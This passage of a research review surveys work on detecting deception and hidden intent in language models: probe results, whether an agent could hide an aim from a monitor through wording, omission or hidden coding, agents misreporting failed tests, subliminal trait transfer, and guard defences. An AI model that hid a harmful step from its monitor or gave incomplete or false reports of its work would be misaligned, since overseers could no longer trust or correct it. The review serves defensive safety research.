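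Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes cannot distinguish a lie from a line in a play. They limit that conclusion to these probes and conditions, so it does not rule out better probes. The training data makes the failure on recital less surprising. "Pretend you are a deceptive person" is a request to play a part, and a model that complies is doing what it was asked. Nobody in the training data is deceived against their wishes, so the probe had no example of what it is supposed to detect.

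### Instructions, falsehoods and aims

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes a related point about labels. An instruction-pair probe learns the label "the instruction was deceptive", but its users want to know whether the model lied. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree at this rate:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of answers in which the model lies after the honest and deceptive instructions, respectively. Suppose d_honest is 2% and d_deceptive is 60%. The instruction and the model's behavior then agree in ½ · (0.98 + 0.60), or 79%, of cases, so in about one case in five, a probe that identified the instruction perfectly would be wrong about whether the model lied.

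An experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such errors matter in practice. Three models answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe distinguished the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But a description of the character preceded all of the false answers and none of the true ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting the description. When both answers followed the same description, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

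They then tested whether the probe was tracking obedience. The model had to do a sum and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", used the wrong brackets, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", used the right ones. The AUROC was 0.170, so the probe usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest. The result also fits the Boeing example, in which a truthful answer went against the role.

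Von Klinski and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training data. To the ordinary true and false statements, they added questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer to each question and labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so the answer that obeyed the instruction was labelled false. The resulting probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character description and 1.000 on the test with brackets. The first result is more impressive because they had designed the training data around the bracket test.

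The repaired probe detects falsehood better, but it is no better at detecting intent. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the model is openly playing a character. They chose this definition because false information could harm users whatever the reason for it. Under this definition, the probe is right to flag a false line spoken in character, although Gupta and colleagues would count that as a false alarm. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want to detect falsehood or intent before they choose labels.

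Jayabahu's main experiment shows how completely a label can mislead. A model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and has to tell it to an ally and give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the task calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so for the same probe:

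AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

For a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu does not attribute the whole gain to the better labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the secret value, so the second probe may simply have found a copy of it.

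### The evidence a claim about intent requires

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained model's activations along the direction the second probe had found, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) reports a similar result for users' intent. Harmful intent was detectable in a model's earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the response was safe.

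Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three levels of evidence they have. The table applies the levels to an invented case, a coding agent that reports "all tests passed" when two failed.

| Level | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What a model does, and how often | The agent misreports failures in 12% of runs |
| Functional | What the behaviour causes | Developers who read the reports release faulty code |
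| Causal | Why it happens | The misreports stop when passing tests earns the agent nothing, while its other mistakes continue |

A claim about intent requires causal evidence, because it is a claim about why a model did something. Researchers have to change the suspected cause, see the behaviour change as predicted, and rule out other explanations such as confusion or role-play. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also calls for causal evidence, since it depends on whether a system would act differently if the outcome were already certain. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour as separate conditions and requires both for deception.

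A probe's AUROC measures how well its scores match a set of labels, so even a perfect AUROC can't establish intent by itself. Operators don't always need to establish intent, and Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or an investigation. It would still be a mistake to describe the resulting flag as proof of what the model was trying to do.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, comes closer to causal evidence. Luikham used some prompts that instructed Llama 3.1 70B to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive, with a language model judging whether Llama had deceived in response to the incentive. Luikham calls this uninstructed deception spontaneous, and it is more like what a deployed monitor would face.

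Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an average accuracy of 98% across honest and deceptive answers when tested on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had an accuracy of 89% when tested on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probes had to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Instructions to lie therefore seem to be a poor source of training data for distinguishing types of spontaneous deception.

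Luikham also steered the model by subtracting a deception direction from its activations. In the spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, a direction derived from instructed deception made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 86% for one derived from spontaneous deception and 35% for random directions. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 scenarios, but the difference from random is large, so something along the deception directions does affect whether this model deceives.

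However, this does not validate the probes. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time, while the best probes mostly used the tokens of the answer. The direction that changes the behaviour therefore differs from the one a monitor would read. Luikham also tested only one model.

### Different kinds of lie

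In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe for Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and tested them on four kinds of lie. The probes' performance differed greatly depending on what the lie was about. If they detected a general intention to deceive, they should work about equally well on all four kinds. The table gives AUROCs for a simple linear probe at an early and a later layer. The last column is for probes trained on half of the same collection. These probes used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

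| What the lie is about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it should keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

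The last column suggests that the activations usually contain a usable signal, though a probe trained and tested on the same collection may also exploit that collection's quirks. The linear probes had learned some other signal, and on the last kind of lie they ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Those lies are denials of dangerous knowledge, which safety training might encourage, so a probe that tracks obedience could score them as honest. Moustafa and colleagues did not test that explanation. More complex probes did not solve the problem either. One that also used interactions between activations averaged 0.42 across the four kinds of lie and both layers, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe.

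Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome such differences by training their probes on much broader data. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, from games of deception to false reports about a tool's results. They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

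The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probe had an advantage because the agent's activations could reflect its secret instructions, which the other monitor never saw. But the presence of those instructions cannot fully explain the probe's score, because steps the agent took after receiving them but before starting on the side task counted as harmless.

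A high AUROC can also come from the text alone. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false statements by agents built on Google's Gemini. The researchers fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations instead of Gemini's. GLM had no access to any private aim of Gemini's, but the probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the deceptive transcripts.

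### Typing errors

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how much errors in spelling, punctuation and capitalisation affect a probe for users' intent. The probe used Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of each message to distinguish harmless messages from malicious ones, such as planted instructions and scams.

In three models, a single typo rotated the activations at the affected token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A language model compared 594 pairs of answers and judged that in 95% of them the typo had not changed how the model understood the request.

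The probe was less robust. With about three small errors per message, mostly near the end, its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, though its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The performance of a more complex probe at the same token dropped just as much, so the weakness came from the choice of token.

David and colleagues tested two ways to repair a probe while still reading activations at a single point. The first trains the probe on messages with errors. The second adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and reads the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of the errors has faded. The system discards the added text before the model answers. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

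| Probe | Clean messages | Messages with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after a fixed text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The fixed text worked better, and the developers did not have to guess which errors users would make. Probes that combine the activations of all the tokens in a message were also robust to a few errors, losing at most half a percentage point. When every second word contained a typo, the probes that could weight some tokens more than others lost about four points, while one that weighted all tokens equally lost 17.

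Unfamiliar data hurt performance far more than typing errors did. The figures above come from tests on the same 29 collections of messages that supplied the training data. David and colleagues also held out whole collections from training and tested on those that contained both kinds of message. In these tests, the original probe's recall on clean text was only 38.9%. Reading the activations after the fixed text raised it to 47.2%.

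## Whether a model could hide an intention through style alone

For a model to hide an aim through style alone, in a report that stays accurate and complete, four premises would have to hold together:

1. The monitor's verdict depends on wording as well as on content.
2. The model can change its wording and keep the content.
3. The model can express the harmful step in wording that the monitor passes.
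4. No other reader or record would reveal the step.

There is direct evidence that wording affects monitors and that models can reword a text when asked. The idea that a model could tailor the wording of its own harmful step to a monitor rests on analogy with what users have done. The last premise is the weakest, because where software records a model's work, comparing that record with the model's report exposes most false reports.

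### Style, indirect statement, omission and coding

People often call four ways of hiding something from a reader "style." Suppose a coding agent runs forty tests and two fail. A plain report would be "Thirty-eight tests passed and two failed."

| What the agent does instead | Example | What a reader needs to learn of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the style | "Of the forty tests, thirty-eight passed, whereas two failed." | Only the report |
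| States it indirectly | "It may be worth waiting before the release." | The context, such as what the user had asked the agent to check |
| Omits it | "Thirty-eight tests passed." | The test log |
| Uses hidden coding | A message in a pattern that only an informed recipient can read | Knowledge of the pattern |

Any competent reader can recognize the same intention when only the style changes. Someone in a hurry might miss the failures if a wordy report left them to the end, but they are still there for a monitor that reads the whole text. Hidden coding uses a pattern in the text to carry a message that the visible sentences do not state. This adds content rather than changing style, so research on it cannot settle whether tone or phrasing could hide an aim.

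Omission is the easiest of the four to mistake for style, because what the model does say can be true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies kinds of deception by language models, separates omission from fabrication and from "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. If a user asks whether the code is ready, answering "Thirty-eight tests passed" without saying how many failed is both an omission and a distortion, since it suggests a yes. The missing number misleads the user, and the tone doesn't contribute.

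If two of forty tests fail, "Thirty-eight tests completed successfully" and "Hey, 38 tests passed" both omit the failures, and a faithful paraphrase of either cannot restore them. Faithfully rewording a complete report does not conceal them either. Comparing an incomplete report with the test log reveals the omission, because the log lists forty results and the report accounts for only thirty-eight.

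The log does not show why the agent left out the failures. It may have done so to get approval, or it may just have written a short summary. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) do not count it as deception when a model abbreviates an answer, drops irrelevant details or openly declines to disclose something. The two failed tests were relevant, but the agent may still have left them out through carelessness.

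### Whether the verdict moves the right way

The first premise has the most evidence. Older guards reversed many of their "unsafe" verdicts after a paraphrase, and all seven of Karne's monitors flagged fewer harmful requests when the wording was indirect. However, Karne's result is more about indirect wording than style. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed the tone or vocabulary of users' English requests, the strongest guards' verdicts hardly changed, but they left the action being judged unchanged.

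A model would also have to predict which way a change in style shifts the monitor's verdict, and politeness shifted the verdicts of two of their guards in opposite directions. A model that never sees its monitor's verdicts can't determine which kind of guard it has, so a change of tone could draw attention as easily as avoid it.

### How well models control their own style

By default, models write in recognisable ways. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in every answer lowered this only to 88.9%, so word choice matters much more than word order.

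Simple instructions did little to hide which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues asked four small open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%. The models followed both instructions, so they can control a feature when someone names it, but their other habits remain.

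Rewriting by a second model removes more. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models from eight families. They also removed the first and last words, formatting, capitalization and punctuation from the paraphrased answers. The table shows how often the classifiers identified the right model. The two columns are not directly comparable, because Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier and far fewer prompts.

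| Version of the answers | Sun and colleagues, five models (%) | Modarres and colleagues, eight families (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 81.4 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased and stripped | Not tested | 55.9 |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1 | Not tested |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 12.5 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as wording, which seems right. Two models that answer the same question may choose different examples and levels of detail, and a paraphrase keeps those choices. So these figures overstate how much of the trace is style. A fair test of style alone would give every model the same content to express.

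Imitation is a harder test of control, and models mostly do badly at it. GPT-4o's imitations of individual writers failed against most of Zeng and Nini's verifiers. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which covers more than 400 everyday authors, also finds that models struggle to imitate a personal style from a few samples. However, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) finds that although models tend to change the style of texts in similar ways, some combinations of model, prompt and settings reproduce the original style very closely.

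A model's style can also shift without anyone asking it to. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), one model took over a conversation that another had begun. The second model's replies moved towards the first model's style, and the effect was still present six turns later. The second model was not copying phrases, since for one model only 1.3% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation. When the researchers reworded that conversation in a third model's style, the second model moved towards the third model's style instead. The surrounding text set the style in these experiments, and nothing suggests that the model chose it to serve an aim.

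Developers can also set a model's style by changing its activations. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, did this in more than a dozen models, using a single direction for each style. This is evidence that the models can produce those styles, but again the researchers, rather than the models, chose which to use.

None of this rules out the second premise, which requires less than imitation or anonymity. A model that is still recognisable as Claude or Gemini could hide an aim by changing only the features its monitor reacts to. Models routinely reword text on request and usually keep the content, but two people who checked the paraphrases in *Contagious Fingerprints* found that between 6% and 18% had lost something important. There is no direct evidence that a model would choose its wording, unprompted, to suit a hidden aim.

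### Wording the harmful step

Whether style can help an agent carry out a harmful step depends on the step. Deleting a folder, for example, takes a command, which the computer executes whatever the agent writes around it. Anthropic's monitor for coding agents ignores the agent's prose for this reason. Such a monitor can still misjudge a command, but not because of the agent's tone.

A model can more easily hide an intention through style when the harm lies in the text itself, as with bad advice to a user or an instruction to another agent. The recipient must understand the text well enough to act on it, but the monitor must not. Since a change of style alone gives both the same content, it can work only if the monitor is worse at interpreting the text than the recipient is.

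Gemma gave harmful help in reply to many softened requests that Karne's monitors missed. This is direct evidence that a monitor can miss a harmful request that the recipient acts on, but it covers only users' requests. The conclusion that a model could hide a harmful step of its own in the same way rests on analogy. The analogy has some support, since a language model wrote nearly all of the indirect versions. It is weaker on the choice of wording, because Karne kept only the versions that passed checks by other models, and a model acting alone would have no such filter.

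### What other readers and records reveal

An agent writes its own report, but the software that runs it logs each command as the agent issues it, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out. The log is therefore a second account, which the agent's phrasing cannot change.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the work that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated how far the work had succeeded. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and confidently reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository, so the user's request was unfulfilled.

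Yang and colleagues then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that takes each claim in a report and looks for support in the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Detection therefore depends on how the model compares claims with the record, as well as on having the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got worse results using a language model as judge. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had found unsupported by the log, and they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

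A detector that checks claims one by one would probably accept "Thirty-eight tests passed", because the claim is true. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the record and look for what the report lacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, did this for 37 programming tasks. They turned facts from the full record of each task, such as failed attempts and remaining risks, into a total of 4,799 questions. A language model then answered the questions from different material.

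| What the model read | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0 |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6 |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7 |

In one task, an agent discovered that users who changed their password and then opened the site on another device might get a server error, but its reports never explained when this would happen. The gap also remained for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, where the final reports supported a score of only 57%, compared with 92% for the full record.

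Better phrasing would not close this gap. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a missing fact to a report, the score did not improve. Adding the evidence behind the fact raised the score by 19 percentage points over the bare mention. Rewriting the reports at about the same length raised the score by eight points when the rewriter could see the full record. The reports had room for more facts, and the rewriter needed the record to supply them.

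Most of these omissions are probably innocent. When Xu and colleagues questioned the agents directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, which they would not do if they were hiding something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports across 5,851 sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven, and the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction. Few users want to hear about every file an agent opened. A monitor that flagged incomplete reports would therefore flag nearly all of them, so it has to look for omissions that matter.

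Cases close to the two failed tests occur in real use. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a report by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its attempts to improve another agent. The report left out four tasks on which the delivered version did worse, although the model had recorded them itself. It also stated that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when the record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. Comparing the report with the record revealed both the omission and the false statement. False claims of completion seem less common in simple tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that most of 14 agent set-ups, run 12 times each, never claimed the job was done after taking a shortcut.

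The fourth premise therefore fails for much of what coding agents do. It is more plausible when a model produces only advice or opinion, because there may be no log to compare with the text, and the only check is then another reader. Today's records also may not stay available or informative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

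Even a complete log will not reveal an aim that the model has not yet acted on.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

One line of research seems to show wording carrying something that no reader can see. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

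1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains something other than numbers.
4. Train a second model, the student, on what is left, without showing it the instruction.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes work by Cloud and colleagues in which student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Teacher models that had learned to misbehave also passed on that behavior through numbers.

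Gisler and colleagues brought the experiment closer to style by replacing the numbers with paraphrases. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, reworded 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher instructed to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students whose teacher had no such instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference for dolphins was still 18 points. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may have remained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B.

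If style is everything in a text except its content, whatever passed from teacher to student here was style, though not in the ordinary sense, because nobody can recognise it in a sentence. Gisler and colleagues looked for words that the dolphin-loving model overused. The most suggestive was "wave", which appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the others.

The signal may be closer to the frequency counts used in stylometry than to what a reader would call tone. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, this kept between 40% and 92% of the subliminal learning effect, which means that much of the signal was how often each number appeared. In OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%.

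The effect also depends on whether the teacher and student are the same model. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 points. When the two models had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called LoRA, and that it usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect in Pythia without LoRA, so LoRA is not necessary, but the effect is fragile in many settings.

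The data also does not convey the teacher's preference as reliably as a message would. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed a student's preference for each of 30 options, such as colours or cities. In 75% of 900 evaluations, another option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

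Subliminal learning therefore gives little support to the idea that a model could hide an intention in the style of a report. In these experiments, the preference spreads as a side effect of training on thousands of examples, and a person or monitor reading the text is not trained on it. The risk is to developers who train one model on another's output and rely on inspecting that output for safety. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly, which could reveal a preference that the paraphrases do not show.

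## What defenders can build on the separation

Developers can make a guard's verdicts more consistent by training it to classify paraphrases the same way, as Pinneri and Louizos did, or by training it on examples of every style under both labels, as Karne did. The guard still returns only a verdict, so a reviewer who sees "unsafe" cannot tell whether it came from the meaning of the request or from a single word. One remedy is to have the guard write down what the user wants before it gives a verdict.

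### Stating the intent before the verdict

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected data for training such guards. They took prompts from a public collection and kept those that three classifiers together rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. Six students then annotated the prompts, writing a sentence on what each was meant to obtain, without its framing, and judging whether it was harmful. In one prompt, the user casts the model as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and asks how to hit targets in a video game. The student wrote that the user wanted tips on aiming in a video game. The dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

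Ferrao and colleagues compared four ways of using the annotations. In supervised training, the guard learns to write the intent and then the verdict. In preference learning, it sees the student's sentence next to a wrong intent that the guard itself produced, and learns to prefer the student's. In distillation, a teacher model writes out reasoning for each example and the guard learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the guard writes its own reasoning and earns a reward:

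reward = format × correct verdict × suitable length × faithful intent

A wrong verdict makes the reward zero. Another language model judges whether the stated intent matches the student's.

| Training method | What changed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Verdict only → intent, then verdict | 0.668 → 0.750 |
| Preference learning | Supervised guard → same guard after learning from wrong intents | 0.792 → 0.795 or 0.786 |
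| Distillation | Reasoning only → reasoning and intent | Higher in 9 of 12 pairs of models |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward for format and verdict → full reward | 0.818 → 0.836 |

The first row averages two validation sets, and the second and fourth rows average five benchmarks. The supervised comparison is the most direct evidence that stating the intent helps. In the reinforcement learning comparison, both guards stated an intent, so the gain came from the extra rewards for stating it correctly and at a suitable length. The resulting guard scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 without special training (0.815) and the best dedicated guard (0.809).

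The gains were uneven. The full reward raised F1 on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words, from 0.904 to 0.958, but lowered it on another benchmark from 0.833 to 0.808. One preference-learning run reached 0.812, but the average over ten runs was 0.795 when the wrong intents had also led to a wrong verdict and 0.786 when they had not. About 30% of the supervised guard's errors remained after both kinds of preference learning and after reinforcement learning.

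When the supervised guard made errors, the intent it wrote down often repeated a cover story. In other cases, it described a harmless aim correctly but still returned "harmful", apparently because of a keyword. Writing the intent first therefore does not guarantee that the verdict will follow from it, but it does let a reviewer see whether the error was in the stated intent or in the verdict.

The extra text takes time. The supervised guard needed about 5 milliseconds per prompt and the one trained by reinforcement learning about 25. The human labels are also less certain than they look in a training set, since the students agreed only moderately with each other and contradicted the original collection's labels on 27.5% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues measured accuracy rather than flip rates, so their results do not establish that stating the intent makes a guard more consistent when someone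 rewords a request.

### Restating the text before judging it

A system can also have a model restate the whole text in plain, uniform wording and give the monitor only the restatement. If two wordings produce the same restatement, the monitor receives identical input, so any difference between its verdicts is noise.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues paraphrased prompts before a model answered them, to disrupt attacks that relied on particular sequences of tokens. They also checked how paraphrasing affected the quality of answers to ordinary prompts.

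In a newer test, Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite consumer complaints about US banks in the styles of 36 kinds of writer, who differed in age, education, social status and region. GPT-4o-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then chose no action (0), help without money (1) or money (2) for each complaint. Both chose slightly more generous remedies for complaints written in the style of college graduates or people with high social status.

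Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 18,000 of these versions in one plain, polite, chronological style, with instructions to preserve every fact and the writer's certainty about it. The table shows the average difference in outcome between groups.

| Model | Groups compared | As written | Restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | College and high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High and low status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
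| Jev | Old and young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev | College and high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

For GPT-4o-mini, restating removed 94% of the education gap and 87% of the status gap. It barely changed how much the facts affected the outcome. Priest had edited some complaints to add a documented bank error and others to blame the writer, and the difference in outcome between the two kept 99% of its size after restating. But the education and status gaps were already small, and a repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. With Jev, restating reversed two gaps instead of closing them, so an operator has to test a restating model together with the monitor that will receive its output.

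Restating also did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. The average difference in GPT-4o-mini's outcome between two versions of the same complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be due to chance. Priest suggests that a restatement is itself a new paraphrase. In terms of the formula, R turned the 36 versions of a complaint into 36 texts that were more alike but not identical, and some of the original differences in vocabulary remained.

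The restatements also changed some facts. Two outside models compared a sample of them with the versions they came from. In 6.5% of cases, at least one model flagged a change that could affect the outcome, but both did so in only 0.2%, so the true rate is uncertain. Even a faithful restatement can lose evidence carried by tone, such as the signs of confusion that researchers need from students' posts.

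#### Restating a request more directly

For harmful requests, a plain style may not be enough, because the monitors that Karne tested missed requests that did not state their aim openly. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, therefore had a model write five more direct versions of each request, without role-play or other framing that the request did not need. Four small language models score the original and each new version from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each text. It then applies these rules:

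1. If any of the six texts scores 6 or more, block the request.
2. If all six score below 3, pass on the original.
3. Otherwise, compare the average score of the new versions with the original's score. If the new versions score higher, pass on the highest-scoring one with a safety warning. If not, pass on the original with a warning.

With a version of Llama 3 that had little safety training, the full system prevented harmful output for an average of 91% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 51% without the rewriting step. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 100% with rewriting and 65% without it. Rewriting did not increase refusals of harmless requests, which stayed at 8% for Llama 3 and fell from 16.5% to 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests used three published attack methods, so they don't show how well the system would work against an attacker who knew about the rewriting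 and planned for it.

The system takes a lot of compute, since each request needs five rewrites and 24 scores. Small changes can also make it worse. Adding a fifth scoring model lowered the defence's success against one attack from 85% to 66% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 32%.

A stated purpose is part of what a text says, so removing it changes content as well as style. If a user writes "for my chemistry class", the restating model has to decide whether the class matters to the request or is only there to reassure. That is much the same judgement that the monitor finds difficult, and a restating model with the same blind spot will make the same mistake earlier. A monitor that reads only the restatement cannot recover what is missing:

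recall = Pr(restatement keeps the aim) × Pr(monitor flags it, given that the aim is kept)

If the restating model keeps the aim in 80% of harmful requests, and the monitor flags 90% of those and none of the rest, recall is 72%, however much developers improve the monitor's handling of style. Scoring the original request too, as SRD-Guard does, catches some of the harmful requests that would otherwise be missed, but it can also add false alarms.

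Some evidence suggests that the choice of model used to infer the user's aim matters. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) describes a defence that uses a separate model for this task. When that model was changed, the success rate of one attack stayed between 9% and 14%, but the false positive rate on XSTest ranged from 3.2% to 12.0%. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that a defence worked better when it picked out the words that expressed the user's aim than when it picked words at random, although random choice is a weak baseline.

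Restating an answer cannot correct a judge's misunderstanding of its content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 cases in which a language model judge badly misgraded a student's answer to a maths problem. After another model rewrote the answers in a standard format, the judge still failed on 88.9% of them.

A simple program can remove unwanted variation in formatting with little risk to the meaning. This is worth doing because *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that people preferred the version with headings, lists or similar formatting in 57% of pairs, while four of five language models preferred it in 73% to 97%. *CARE* (2026) applies fixed rules to agents' commands before checking them, such as removing unnecessary wrappers and making quotation marks uniform. Its stated aim is "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery", a sensible limit for any rule-based restatement.

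### Keeping style from weakening a model's safety training

A model can learn the same kind of shortcut as a monitor. Many companies fine-tune a finished model, training it further on examples of their own, and those examples often share a format. If a model sees thousands of harmless requests for lists and answers them all, it may learn that requests for lists are safe to answer.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists or poems. The model then answered more harmful requests of every kind, but the increase was largest for those that asked for the same format as the training data. Mixing in requests with no set format reduced the effect.

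The SafeStyle defence adds 50 safety examples to the training data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. The requests ask for the same format as the company's own data, so the format also appears in requests that the model should refuse. The table shows how fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples changed the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered, in percentage points. The harmful test requests had the same style as the training data.

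| Style of the training data | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 12B. In all 18 combinations of model and style, the model answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning with SafeStyle than before, and SafeStyle beat every other defence in 17 of them.

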